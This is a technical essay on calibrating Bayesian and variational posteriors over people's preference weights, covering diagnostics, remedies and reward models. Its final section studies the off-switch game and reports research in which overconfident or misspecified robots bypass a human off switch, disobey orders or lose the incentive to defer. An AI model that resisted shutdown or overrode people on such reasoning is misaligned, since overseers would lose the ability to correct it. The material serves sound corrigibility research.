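The log score on the first contrast distinguishes the prior from the exact posterior, which coverage can't do. The two contrasts are independent under all three posteriors, so their log scores can be added. The total is −5.33 for the mean-field fit and −3.39 for the prior, so by this measure the company would have done better to ignore all forty answers than to use that fit.

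The log score penalises an overconfident variational posterior q heavily because q's expected score is lower than that of the exact posterior p by the average of KL(p ‖ q). Unlike KL(q ‖ p), this divergence heavily penalises q for leaving out values that are plausible under p.

### Checking the fit to one person's answers

SBC measures average performance over simulated people, so it can't show whether q is accurate for a particular customer. To check that, the analyst can run a long MCMC chain on the customer's real answers and compare each contrast's standard deviation in the chain with its standard deviation under q. This is too slow to do for every customer but practical for a sample, which should include people with few answers and people whose questions didn't cover some trade-offs. With three objectives, a grid works just as well as MCMC.

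The MCMC chain needs checking too. Talts and colleagues ran SBC on the standard eight schools model and found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave biased results under one parameterization. The sampler passed after they reparameterized the model.

A cheaper check reuses draws from q. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, propose the following:

1. Draw S latents from q.
2. For each one, compute the ratio r = p(D | z)p(z) / q(z). This is proportional to the exact posterior divided by q, so the unknown p(D) doesn't matter.
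3. Take the largest ratios, up to 3√S of them or a fifth of the draws, whichever is fewer.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them and report its shape parameter, k-hat.

Large ratios occur where q has too little probability. If a few are enormous, their distribution has a heavy tail and k-hat is high. Yao and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as good, values from 0.5 to 0.7 as usable and anything higher as unreliable. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) states a newer rule, which sets the limit at the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S). With S = 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.67.

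For preference weights, the redundant direction in z can cause a false alarm. For the person who answered 100 questions about two objectives, mean-field makes the interval for the contrast about 1.4 times too wide, but it also makes the interval for the common shift far too narrow. In theory, the narrow shift alone gives a k-hat of about 0.95. Computing the ratio for the contrasts only avoids this problem. This is straightforward because the contrasts have a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian distribution under q, and the likelihood depends only on them.

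With that change, k-hat doesn't indicate a problem in the two-objective example, because a posterior that is too wide produces no large ratios. In the courier example, k-hat is about 0.91 in theory, which correctly indicates a problem but doesn't show which contrast is wrong. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends also computing k-hat for the ratio multiplied by the quantity of interest, which makes the check more specific.

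A low k-hat is weaker evidence than a high one because k-hat can't detect a second peak that q never samples. If q covers only one of two equally common groups of customers, every ratio is about the same and k-hat is close to zero. SBC may reveal the missing group, because it draws simulated people from both.

*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) shows that k-hat can be low when the approximation is poor, even if the posterior has only one peak. Huggins and colleagues approximated the posterior of two correlated regression coefficients with a q that treats them as independent, using a different divergence from the usual one. K-hat was 0.34, but the error in the covariance was 0.72, compared with 0.93 for the exact covariance itself. Reweighting the draws by their smoothed ratios cut the error to 0.11. They conclude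 that k-hat indicates whether q is a good starting point for reweighting, not whether q itself is accurate.

K-hat is more useful for rejecting bad fits than for approving good ones. In a linear regression with 100 coefficients, Yao and colleagues obtained a k-hat of 0.61 on one dataset, which counts as usable, but SBC gave U-shaped histograms for the coefficients they plotted. In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to exploding stars, k-hat was not an effective guide to the quality of the distance estimates.

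### Calibrated predictions from miscalibrated weights

Choice predictions are calibrated if people accept 70% of the offers that the model gives a 70% chance of acceptance. This is much easier to check than the calibration of weights, because choices are observable. But a model can pass this check while its intervals for the weights are badly wrong.

The courier example is such a case. Suppose the company asks one more question about safety against equal parts of cost and speed, and the estimated log-odds of acceptance are 0.6. The exact posterior and mean-field both predict a 64% chance of acceptance. Mean-field's predictions on questions like these are therefore almost perfectly calibrated, even though its 95% interval for cost against speed contains the true value 45% of the time.

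The error appears when the company offers the service that gives up one point on cost to gain three on speed. For customers whose safety weight is about a third, mean-field predicts that 95% will accept, while the exact posterior predicts about 78%.

Predictions can improve even as the approximate posterior gets worse. Yao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with an independent q and steadily increased the correlation between the predictors. The approximation got worse, but its log score on unseen outcomes improved because the outcomes became easier to predict. The score alone was misleading, though comparing it with the exact posterior's score would have revealed the problem.

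When nobody records who gave which answer, even perfect predictions don't determine people's preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the share of functions that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares. For example, if half the population ranks three options a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the two halves rank them b, a, c and c, a, b. The method therefore aims only to match the shares, not to recover the true mixture.

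### What simulation cannot test

Tests that use true weights rely on simulated people, because nobody can observe a real person's weights. Simulated people obey the model's assumptions. If the analyst uses β = 6 both to generate answers and to fit them, the exact posterior has 95% coverage. But if real customers have β = 2, the estimates and their intervals will both be wrong, as in the earlier example of one-for-one swaps. SBC can't detect this error, because it never uses a real answer. For this reason, Modrák and colleagues recommend combining it with checks against real data.

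The same problem arises in fields with much better simulators. In *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an amortised variational method on highly realistic simulated images of the sky, where the true position and brightness of every star and galaxy are known. The method was well but not perfectly calibrated on further simulated images. They warn that the simulations will be at least somewhat wrong for real images. Simulated choices probably imitate people less accurately than these images imitate the sky.

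SBC can't test a return-based score like the one in Dynamic Preference Inference, because step 2 needs a probability for each possible set of data, which the score doesn't provide. An analyst could add a denominator by listing the alternatives, but would then be testing a different model. MCMC and k-hat still work, since neither needs a normalised likelihood. They can show whether q is close to the distribution the score defines, but not whether that distribution is a sensible belief about a person's preferences.

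### Partial substitutes

Held-out choices are the most practical check on real people, provided they involve trade-offs that the fitted questions left out. If the courier company offered the faster, more expensive service to 100 of the customers described above, the mean-field approximation would predict about 95 acceptances. If only 78 accepted, the gap would be about four standard errors. Randomly holding out some of the original forty questions would not have revealed this gap.

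Even well-chosen questions can't reveal every error in the width of a posterior. In the earlier logit example, detecting a halved standard deviation at two standard errors would take nearly half a million choices.

Repeated questions show how consistent people are, which helps to check β. They also allow a split test. The analyst fits the model separately to two halves of a person's answers, ideally from different days. The analyst then divides the difference between the two estimates of a contrast by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their stated standard deviations. Across many people, these ratios should have a standard deviation of about 1, or a little less because the prior pulls both estimates towards the same centre. A much larger value means that the intervals are too narrow or that preferences changed between the sessions.

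Passing the split test proves much less, because any error that affects both halves equally, such as a habit of favouring the option on the left, cancels out. In the courier example, both halves give an estimate of zero for cost against speed, so they agree perfectly even though neither contains any information about it.

Simulating people from a model other than the fitted one tests assumptions that ordinary SBC leaves untested. The analyst keeps the fitting code unchanged but generates answers with, for example, a different β, probit noise, errors shared across a sitting or weights that drift. The analyst can still measure coverage because the true weights are known. Chan and colleagues' simulations of irrational people, described earlier, are a test of this kind. The results show which departures from the model harm calibration most, but not which ones occur in real people.

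The evidence from real people so far (VISTA's accuracy on survey answers and Eldagla and colleagues' results for chatbot users) measures how well a model predicts responses, not how often an interval contains someone's true weights. A researcher could get closer to measuring the latter by paying volunteers 2 cents for each point of cost score, 3 for speed and 5 for safety, then estimating their weights from their choices. If the volunteers cared only about the payment, their true weights would be (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The test would include human mistakes, though people may make different mistakes when they follow a payment rule than when they weigh up what they want themselves.

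## Correcting an overconfident posterior

The remedy for an overconfident posterior depends on the cause. If q has the wrong shape, the analyst needs a more flexible family or a sampler. If each answer counts for too much, the analyst needs to reduce its weight. Applying the wrong remedy can make the intervals worse. In the courier example, mean-field made the interval for safety against the other two objectives too wide and the interval for cost against speed far too narrow, so no single change of scale can fix both.

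### A more flexible approximation

The simplest repair is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The analyst replaces z = μ + σ ⊙ ε with z = μ + Lε, where L is a lower-triangular matrix, so that the covariance is LLᵀ. The rest of the eight-step algorithm stays the same except for the KL term, which becomes

KL(q ‖ p(z)) = ½ [‖μ‖² + tr(LLᵀ) − d − 2 Σ_k log L_kk]

This q can match the courier posterior almost exactly, including the wide interval for cost against speed. With three objectives, a full-covariance q over the two independent contrasts has five parameters, one fewer than a mean-field q over z. With 100 objectives, it has 5,049, compared with 200 for mean-field.

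For large problems, Zhang and colleagues describe a covariance matrix with fewer parameters, BBᵀ plus a diagonal matrix, where B has only a few columns. Their largest model of pasta purchases has 76 coefficients per store, so a full covariance matrix has 2,926 distinct entries. With three columns in B, the smaller form needs about 300. For one person's preference weights, this form suits the precision matrix better than the covariance matrix, because each new kind of question adds information in one direction and leaves the others as wide as the prior. In the courier example, the precision matrix is the identity plus a single column times its transpose.

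A full-covariance Gaussian still has one peak and no skew. A normalizing flow removes both restrictions by passing a Gaussian draw ε through invertible functions with adjustable parameters. If f is the combined function and z = f(ε), then

log q(z) = log N(ε; 0, I) − log |det ∂f/∂ε|

The determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space, so the ELBO remains computable. A function that stretches high draws more than low ones can represent the skewed posterior of someone who always picks the safer option. Flows take more computation to train, and q can still cover one peak of the posterior and miss another. The evidence from preference models is also limited. Kim and Kim's flow improved accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show whether the intervals were right.

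Importance-weighted bounds change the objective instead of the family. The analyst draws K latents from q, computes the ratio r_k = p(D | z_k)p(z_k) / q(z_k) for each, and maximises

E[log (r_1 + … + r_K)/K]

With K = 1 this is the ELBO, and a larger K brings the bound closer to log p(D). To sample from the improved posterior, the analyst draws K latents and keeps one, with probability proportional to its ratio. In the Gaussian version of the courier example, a large K favours an independent q with standard deviations of about 0.71, 1.00 and 1.00. This q has the correct spread for cost against speed but is far too wide for the safety contrast (1.00 instead of 0.16), which reweighting then narrows. A thousand draws from this q are worth about 200 independent draws from the posterior. Reweighting the original mean-field fit would be unreliable, because it has too few draws in the tails (its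 k-hat was 0.91). The method is harder to use with many objectives, because a few draws tend to receive nearly all the weight.

Linear response keeps the mean-field fit and corrects its covariance afterwards. Suppose the analyst adds a small term t(z₂ − z₃) to the log posterior. The exact posterior mean of z₂ − z₃ then changes with t at a rate equal to the variance of z₂ − z₃. In the courier example, t = 0.1 moves the mean by 0.2, so the variance is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. Mean-field gets the means of a Gaussian posterior right, so its mean also moves by 0.2, although its σ is wrong. The analyst doesn't need to refit, because the second derivatives of the ELBO at its maximum give the same answer. With d objectives, this requires solving a linear system of size 2d.

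The correction needs a true maximum, so the analyst first has to refine the encoder's output for each person. It also measures only the variance around the peak that q has found. For the new customer who might belong to either of two groups, it would give a variance of about 0.25, when the correct value is 4.25. Liu and Li (2025), in *Bend to Mend*, cite Giordano, Broderick and Jordan's work on such corrections, but point out that guaranteed coverage requires more than a corrected variance.

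### When to sample instead

For one person with a few objectives, the easiest solution is often to drop the variational approximation. With forty answers, 20,000 steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo need 800,000 evaluations of a logistic curve, which compiled code can do in well under a second. With three objectives, a grid is even simpler. Both methods handle correlation and skew, but neither corrects a wrong likelihood. A grid will find a second peak if its steps are fine enough. A chain can get stuck on one peak, so the analyst should run several from different starting points.

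Variational inference is still worth using when the system has to repeat the calculation many times. Refitting a million users takes almost 12 days of processor time, even at one second each. The questioning policy in *Preference Construction* needed speed for the same reason. Variational inference is also worth using for large population models. Zhang and colleagues fitted simulated data with up to 5 million observations and 90,000 random coefficients, and over half a million pasta sales from 381 stores. They explain that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scales poorly for these models because every step needs the gradient for all the random coefficients.

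"Calibrated" can be misleading in this field, because choice modellers often use "calibrate" to mean fitting a model to data. For smaller samples, Zhang and colleagues judge their method by its agreement with MCMC. Such agreement shows that q approximates the exact posterior well, but not that its 95% intervals contain people's true tastes 95% of the time.

A service can also combine the two approaches by fitting the population with variational inference, then sampling each person's weights with the fitted population as the prior. This works only if the population fit is accurate, because any error in it would carry over into the sampled weights.

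### Choosing how much each answer counts

A better approximation doesn't help when the exact posterior itself is too narrow, for example because one person's answers share errors. The usual remedy is a generalised posterior, which multiplies the log-likelihood by a learning rate η. This has the same effect as a KL weight of 1/η. If the prior has little influence, the width of the intervals is proportional to 1/√η, so coverage depends on the rate as follows:

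| Learning rate, relative to the correct one | Relative width | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.00 | 99.99% |
| Half | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| Correct | 1.00 | 95% |
| Double | 0.71 | 83% |
| Four times | 0.50 | 67% |
| Ten times | 0.32 | 46% |

Syring and Martin proposed choosing η with the bootstrap, which imitates new data by resampling the existing data. For each candidate rate, the analyst refits the model to many resampled datasets and counts how often the interval contains the original estimate. With 20 rates and 200 resamples, this takes 4,000 MCMC runs. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, replaces most of those runs with reweighting. For one contrast and a 95% interval, the algorithm is:

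1. List the candidate rates in increasing order and draw M latents by MCMC at the lowest rate, η₀.
2. Move to the next rate η and reweight the draws to match it. If their effective sample size is below a threshold such as M/2, run MCMC again at η and make that the new η₀.
3. Estimate the contrast by its weighted average over the draws.
4. Give the n answers random weights w_i that add up to n, using a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. Some answers now count more and others less, as in a bootstrap sample.
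5. Multiply the importance of each draw by exp(−Σ_i (ηw_i − η₀)ℓ_i), where ℓ_i is the negative log-likelihood of answer i under that draw.
6. Find the weighted share of draws below the estimate from step 3. If it is between 2.5% and 97.5%, the interval for this reweighted dataset contains the estimate.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 many times. The share of successes is the estimated coverage at η.
8. Continue to higher rates until coverage falls clearly below 95%, then choose the rate whose coverage was closest to 95%.

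With 200 repetitions, the standard error of the estimated coverage is about 1.5 percentage points, which corresponds to an error of roughly 13% in η. Sugasawa reports that the method calibrates as accurately as the existing bootstrap approach with a small fraction of the computation, in examples that include quantile regression and support vector machines. The effective sample size in step 2 doesn't directly check the random weights in step 4, so a few draws could still dominate some repetitions. With several parameters, the algorithm matches their average coverage to 95%, so one could have 99% coverage and another 91%. The argument for the method is heuristic and doesn't guarantee coverage at the selected rate.

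The bootstrap has to preserve the correlation between errors. In the earlier example of forty answers with error correlations of 0.1, the correct learning rate is about 0.2. Resampling single answers treats them as independent, so the algorithm would set the rate near 1 and coverage would stay near 62%. The analyst would have to resample whole sittings instead, which is impossible if the person answered in only one sitting.

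Even perfect calibration of this kind may not give coverage of the person's true weights, because when the model is wrong, the target is the parameter value that minimises the average loss. In the earlier example of one-for-one swaps, where the analyst assumed β = 6 instead of 2, resampling the answers moves the estimate about as much as the interval implies. The algorithm therefore leaves η near 1, and the interval still excludes the estimate that the correct β would give.

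Another option avoids the learning rate. In *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models*, Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026) replace the likelihood with a product of probabilities, one for each observation. For each parameter value, they choose probabilities that are as close to equal as possible while making the weighted data satisfy the condition for the best fit at that value. They prove that the posterior's spread matches the sampling variability of their estimator in large samples, even when the model is wrong. A similar method for choices would work poorly with short or one-sided records. If someone accepts every offer to trade one objective for another, every answer pushes the estimate the same way. No set of positive weights can balance the answers, so the substitute likelihood is zero everywhere.

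### Trustworthy variational Bayes

Liu and Li apply the learning rate to the variational posterior itself, so that one adjustment can offset both a poor approximation and a wrong scale of evidence. Their method, Trustworthy Variational Bayes, splits the data into two halves. For each rate, the analyst treats the estimate from the first half as the true value and fits q to bootstrap samples of the second half. The method selects the rate at which about 95% of the resulting intervals contain that value. One version starts with a rate of η = 1 and lowers it step by step. The other saves the fits for a grid of rates, so the analyst can look up a rate for any parameter later.

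They tested the method on a mixture of two Gaussian clusters with 1,000 to 3,000 observations, repeating each simulation 500 times. Both versions had close to 95% coverage for the share of data in the larger cluster, while ordinary variational inference had substantially lower coverage. Results were similar for the sum of the coefficients in a mixture of regressions. On 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, the interval for the larger cluster's share widened from 0.584–0.698 to 0.538–0.726. Nobody knows the true share, so this example can't show whether the wider interval has better coverage.

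In the geyser data, different parameters also needed very different rates. One cluster mean needed no correction (η = 1), while another needed η = 0.127. For the second, the interval for the waiting time widened from 53.5–55.9 minutes to 52.0–60.4, and its centre moved by about 1.5 minutes because a lower rate gives the prior more influence. Each rate produces a different posterior, so a system that needs the probability that one whole parcel option is better than another can't get it by combining intervals computed at different rates.

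Using half the data as a stand-in for the truth is also a problem, because the stand-in has its own sampling error, about as large as the error of each fit to the other half. Even if an exact posterior had perfect coverage, its intervals would contain the stand-in only about 74% of the time on average, so the method would tend to widen them unnecessarily. Liu and Li's proof relies on the stand-in converging to the truth, which isn't enough because the intervals shrink at the same rate as the stand-in's error. Syring and Martin's version avoids this problem because its resamples are centred on the estimate being tested. Simulated coverage was near 95% for the two models tested, which is encouraging but weaker support than a general guarantee.

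Small samples are also a problem, as Liu and Li acknowledge. If a person gave forty answers, each half would have twenty. The method also takes a lot of computation. A grid of 100 rates with 200 resamples each needs 20,000 fits, although they can run in parallel.

### Variational bagging

Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, average many fits instead of choosing a learning rate. They draw B bootstrap datasets of size M from the n observations, fit q to each and combine the results into an equal mixture. The centres of the fits vary from one resample to another, and this variation contains the correlations that mean-field leaves out. In large samples, the covariance of the mixture is approximately

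(1/M) [Ṽ⁻¹ + V⁻¹DV⁻¹]

where V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation, D is the covariance of its gradient, and Ṽ is V with the off-diagonal entries set to zero. The first term comes from the width of each fit and the second from the movement of the centres. The second is the target, because it describes the estimate's real sampling variability even if the model is wrong.

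With M = n, the mixture is wider than the target. For a correct model, Fan and colleagues recommend halving the diagonal entries of the mixture's covariance matrix and keeping the off-diagonal ones, on the grounds that the two terms that make up the covariance have the same diagonal. That is true only if the parameters are uncorrelated. In their own example of two means with a correlation of 0.5, the target variance is 1 (in units of 1/n), but each mean-field fit has a variance of 0.75. The mixture's variance is 1.75, and halving it gives 0.875, which is too small. They also suggest choosing M so that the total variance matches the target. This gives M = n v*/(v* − v), where v is the ordinary variational variance and v* is the bagged variance with M = n. For example, if v = 1 and v* = 3, M is 1.5n.

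In the two-mean example, the bagged regions closely matched those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo when B was at least 30, even with 50 observations. The coverage results come from neural networks that assume Gaussian noise when the real noise has heavier tails:

| Simulated data | Ordinary variational inference | Bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, t noise | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Linear, Laplace noise | 93.8% | 94.6% |
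| Nonlinear, t noise | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| Nonlinear, Laplace noise | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Seven predictors, t noise | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| Seven predictors, Laplace noise | 93.5% | 95.0% |

These nominal 95% intervals are for the observed responses, not the parameters. Most of their width comes from noise in the responses, so their coverage can be close to 95% even when the parameter uncertainty is badly wrong. Preference weights are parameters, so the table is only weak evidence that bagging would calibrate their uncertainty estimates.

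Fan and colleagues prove that credible regions from bagging with M = n aren't overconfident in large samples. But the theorem requires V to be invertible, which means that the data must carry information about every parameter. In the courier example, they carry none about cost against speed. Resampling the answers never moves the estimate of that contrast, so bagging adds nothing to its interval. The remedies have these effects on the standard deviations:

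| Method | Safety against the rest | Cost against speed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.16 | 1.41 |
| Mean-field | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Full covariance or linear response | 0.16 | 1.41 |
| Bagging with M = n | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Learning rate chosen for safety | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The last row assumes that the analyst allows learning rates above 1. The safety interval was too wide, so calibrating it roughly triples the learning rate. This cuts the coverage of the interval for cost against speed from 45% to about 28%. Calibrating on cost against speed instead wouldn't help, because the bootstrap estimate of its coverage is 100% at every rate. An analyst who knew the true coverage could raise it to 90% by lowering the learning rate η to 0.042, but the safety interval would then be more than five times as wide as it should be.

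Bagging may help more when the posterior has two peaks. Different resamples or starting points can lead q to fit different groups of customers, and the mixture then covers both. But the share of fits that reach each group depends partly on the starting points, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the group's probability.

### A reward model with a falling KL weight

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents the In-Context Reward Model (ICRM), which is trained to estimate the strength of the evidence along with the preference. ICRM reads N example comparisons in its prompt and predicts which of two new responses fits the same preferences. Its latent variable is the probability that the first response is preferred, not a set of preference weights. For each response, the model outputs a utility u and a confidence score s. The difference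 in utilities gives the mean m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂))), and the confidence scores sum to a concentration τ. The posterior is Beta(mτ, (1 − m)τ), which is narrower when τ is larger.

The loss for each training pair is the negative expected log-likelihood of its label plus λ/N times the KL divergence from a uniform prior. The KL weight therefore falls as the number of examples grows. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single label, the best concentration is

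τ = 2 + N/λ

With eight examples and λ = 0.1, the best τ is 82, as if the model had seen the label 80 times. The formula doesn't depend on what the examples show, so the best τ is the same whether they agree, contradict each other or concern an unrelated topic. Averaging over pairs with mixed labels changes the best mean but not the best τ. If the first response wins in 75% of similar cases, the optimum is Beta(61, 21), with a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.83.

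A weight of 1/N would be correct if the loss averaged the log-likelihood over N observations of the same probability. Here the loss contains only one label for the new pair. The examples come from other prompts, and Hong and colleagues describe them as contextual evidence rather than repeated observations of that pair. The falling weight is therefore a training schedule that Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

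In their experiments, ICRM's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. To test what they call calibrated steerability, they reversed a share r of the examples and measured the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. The average gap between that share and r fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64.

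A small gap doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose 70% of people hold the reversed preference on every pair. A calibrated model would give the reversed choice a probability of 0.7, so it would always select that choice, for an error of 0.3 on the test. Across the eleven values of r that Hong and colleagues used, such a model would have an average gap of about 0.18, worse than ICRM's. The test also doesn't use τ, so it can't show whether the Beta intervals are too narrow.

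An ablation on safety data supports the KL term. With 32 examples, the average gap was 0.25 without the term, 0.14 with a fixed weight and 0.10 with the falling weight. With four examples, the fixed weight did better than the falling one, at 0.20 against 0.24. These results are useful for steering a model. To test the intervals, a researcher could collect many people's judgements on each pair and check how often the share who prefer the first response falls inside the stated interval.

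### Wide intervals around biased estimates

Widening the intervals can hide a bias without removing it. Suppose estimates of the safety weight have a standard deviation of 0.05. They are unbiased for three-quarters of users and 0.10 too high for the rest, who tend to pick whichever option appears first. An interval of ±0.10 covers the true weight for 95% of the first group but only about 50% of the second. Widening it to ±0.144 for everyone brings average coverage to 95%, but coverage is 99.6% for the unbiased group and 81% for the biased one.

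The centre of the interval is also unchanged. A biased user whose true safety weight is 0.40 still gets an estimate of about 0.50, and a system that ranks options by expected utility makes the same mistakes. Changing the order of the options would remove the bias at its source, and the original intervals would then be wide enough.

| Symptom | Likely fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals are too narrow for trade-offs that the questions left out | Independent entries in q | Full covariance, or MCMC for one person |
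| Different starting points give different confident answers | More than one peak | A grid, or several MCMC chains |
| Refitting q for one person changes the encoder's output a lot | Amortisation gap | Refine each person's fit, or improve the encoder |
| Reversing a user's answers leaves q unchanged | Posterior collapse | Retrain so that the model uses the latent |
| Changing the reward units changes the intervals | No proper likelihood | Model the choice between alternatives |
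| The likelihood is sound but the KL weight isn't 1 | Wrong scale of evidence | Set the KL weight to 1, allowing for any averaging of the log-likelihood |
| Estimates from different days disagree by more than their intervals allow | Shared errors or changing preferences | Resample whole sittings to set the learning rate, or let the weights drift |
| Simulated tests pass but real choices on new trade-offs don't match | Wrong choice model or β | Change the likelihood and refit |
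| Average coverage is right but one group's is low | Bias in that group | Correct the questions or the model for that group |

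## Acting on the estimate: when to ask, defer or proceed

Once a system has a posterior over someone's preferences, it can carry out its best plan, ask a question first, or propose the plan and let the person veto it. An overconfident system can choose wrongly among these even when its best estimate is accurate.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a plan would benefit someone by t compared with doing nothing, and the posterior for t is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ. Going ahead is worth 0.5 on average. A system that could learn t first would go ahead only if t were positive, so it would get the average of max(t, 0). The difference is the value of information:

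V(σ) = σφ(0.5/σ) − 0.5Φ(−0.5/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. V is the average harm that learning t would prevent.

In the courier example, the contrast between cost and speed had a correct standard deviation of 1.41, but the mean-field estimate was 0.43. If t rises one for one with that contrast, V is about 0.35 under the correct posterior and 0.025 under the mean-field one. Suppose asking a question uses 0.1 worth of the person's time. A system with the correct posterior asks, and gets 0.75 on average after subtracting that 0.1. The overconfident system proceeds without asking and gets 0.5 on average. It estimates a 12% chance that the plan is harmful, when the correct figure is 36%.

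The same thing happens with the service that scores one point worse on cost and three points better on speed. If the safety weight is held at a third and the posterior for the contrast is Gaussian, learning the other two weights is worth about 0.06 under the correct posterior and 0.0003 under the mean-field one.

Real answers are noisy, which makes overconfidence more harmful. If an answer measures t with a standard deviation of 1.41, it is worth 0.20 under the correct posterior and less than a millionth under the mean-field posterior. The overconfident system also updates too little on any answer it gets. After an answer of −1, the correct estimate of t falls to −0.25, which would cancel the plan, but the mean-field estimate falls only to 0.375, so the system goes ahead.

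With several options, the analyst can compute the value of information from draws:

1. Draw several thousand weight vectors from the posterior.
2. Compute the utility of every option under each draw.
3. Average each option's utility over the draws, and note the highest average.
4. Take the highest utility under each draw, average these, and subtract the figure from step 3.

The result is the value of learning the weights exactly, so no question about the weights can be worth more. In the first parcel example, with three candidate weight vectors, this value is 0.030 after the person has chosen B once and 0.012 after the second choice. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.02, the system should stop asking after the second choice and send the parcel by option B.

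### Letting a person veto the plan

V(σ) is also the value of letting an informed person veto the plan. If the person allows the plan when t is positive and stops it otherwise, the average result is again the average of max(t, 0).

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this idea to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what utility U its plan would bring. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

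Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan with utility U. If the person always decides correctly and U is normal with mean 0.5, Δ equals V(σ). It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

The robot has a reason to keep the switch only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off with probability p, the expected benefit would fall from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − p), and the robot would do better to prevent the shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the incentive to keep the switch as a partial answer to the worry that capable agents will resist shutdown because they can't achieve their goals when switched off. But the size of this incentive depends on the robot's stated uncertainty. In the example above, mean-field makes the incentive about 14 times too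 small.

### When the reason to defer disappears

People make mistakes, and the robot has to weigh these against its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who allows the plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), where β is the rationality coefficient (they use its reciprocal). If the robot's belief is Gaussian with a positive mean μ, waiting is better than acting exactly when

β > 2μ/σ²

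A benefit of size u is exp(2μu/σ²) times as probable as a harm of the same size, but the person is exp(βu) times as likely to veto the harm. Vetoes do more good than damage if exp(βu) is the larger factor.

With μ = 0.5, waiting is worthwhile for any β above 0.5 under the correct posterior, but only for β above 5.5 under mean-field. For a person with β = 2, waiting for their decision gains 0.27 under the correct posterior but appears to lose 0.08 under mean-field, so a robot using mean-field bypasses the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a similar warning about a robot that is too certain of what someone wants and knows that the person is irrational. Bypassing the person is sometimes right, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an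 off switch.

A wrong model can also remove the reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors in the robot's reward function leave it with no incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose the courier company scores options on cost, speed and safety but ignores privacy. Leaving parcels with a neighbour scores 0.2 higher on all three, so its estimated benefit is 0.2 whatever the weights are, with a standard deviation of zero even under the exact posterior. A customer who vetoes the plan for privacy reasons appears to be mistaken, and calibrating the three weights better can't correct that.

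*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates this problem with robots that infer a linear reward from a person's orders and may disobey them. Robots whose reward model lacked some of the features the person cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model instead had extra, irrelevant features, the robots were more obedient than necessary but still did better than the one that always obeyed. For preference weights, this suggests including an objective when it is unclear whether the person cares about it.

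Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. A robot that acts on the maximum likelihood estimate should nearly always agree with a person's first order, because a single order rarely conflicts with every possible reward. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something, so it should obey. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The maximum likelihood robot also acts the same way whatever β it assumes, unlike one that uses the posterior mean, but only because the reward parameters can take any scale. Preference weights must sum to one, and in the earlier example of one-for-one swaps, changing the assumed β from 2 to 6 reversed a decision.

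Even with a correct model, the robot also defers less as it learns, because Δ falls to zero as σ does. In the simulations, obedience fell until the robot followed only optimal orders. The robot can stop deferring well before it is certain. For example, with μ = 0.5 and a person whose β is 2, waiting stops being worthwhile once σ falls below 0.71, when the plan still has a 24% chance of being harmful.

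Milli and colleagues defend this behaviour. They prove that, in independent rounds with a linear reward, a robot acting on the posterior mean never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The proof assumes the posterior is right. They conclude that for now robots should lean towards obedience, because their models of people will contain errors. The off-switch game also assumes the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

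Some researchers therefore look for stronger guarantees:

- *Human Control* (2023) proves that a preference-learning agent will shut down when it should, but only under conditions such as the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knowing what the person has observed.
- *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the person send a shutdown command alongside their preferences, and requires that the agent neither block nor force its own shutdown.
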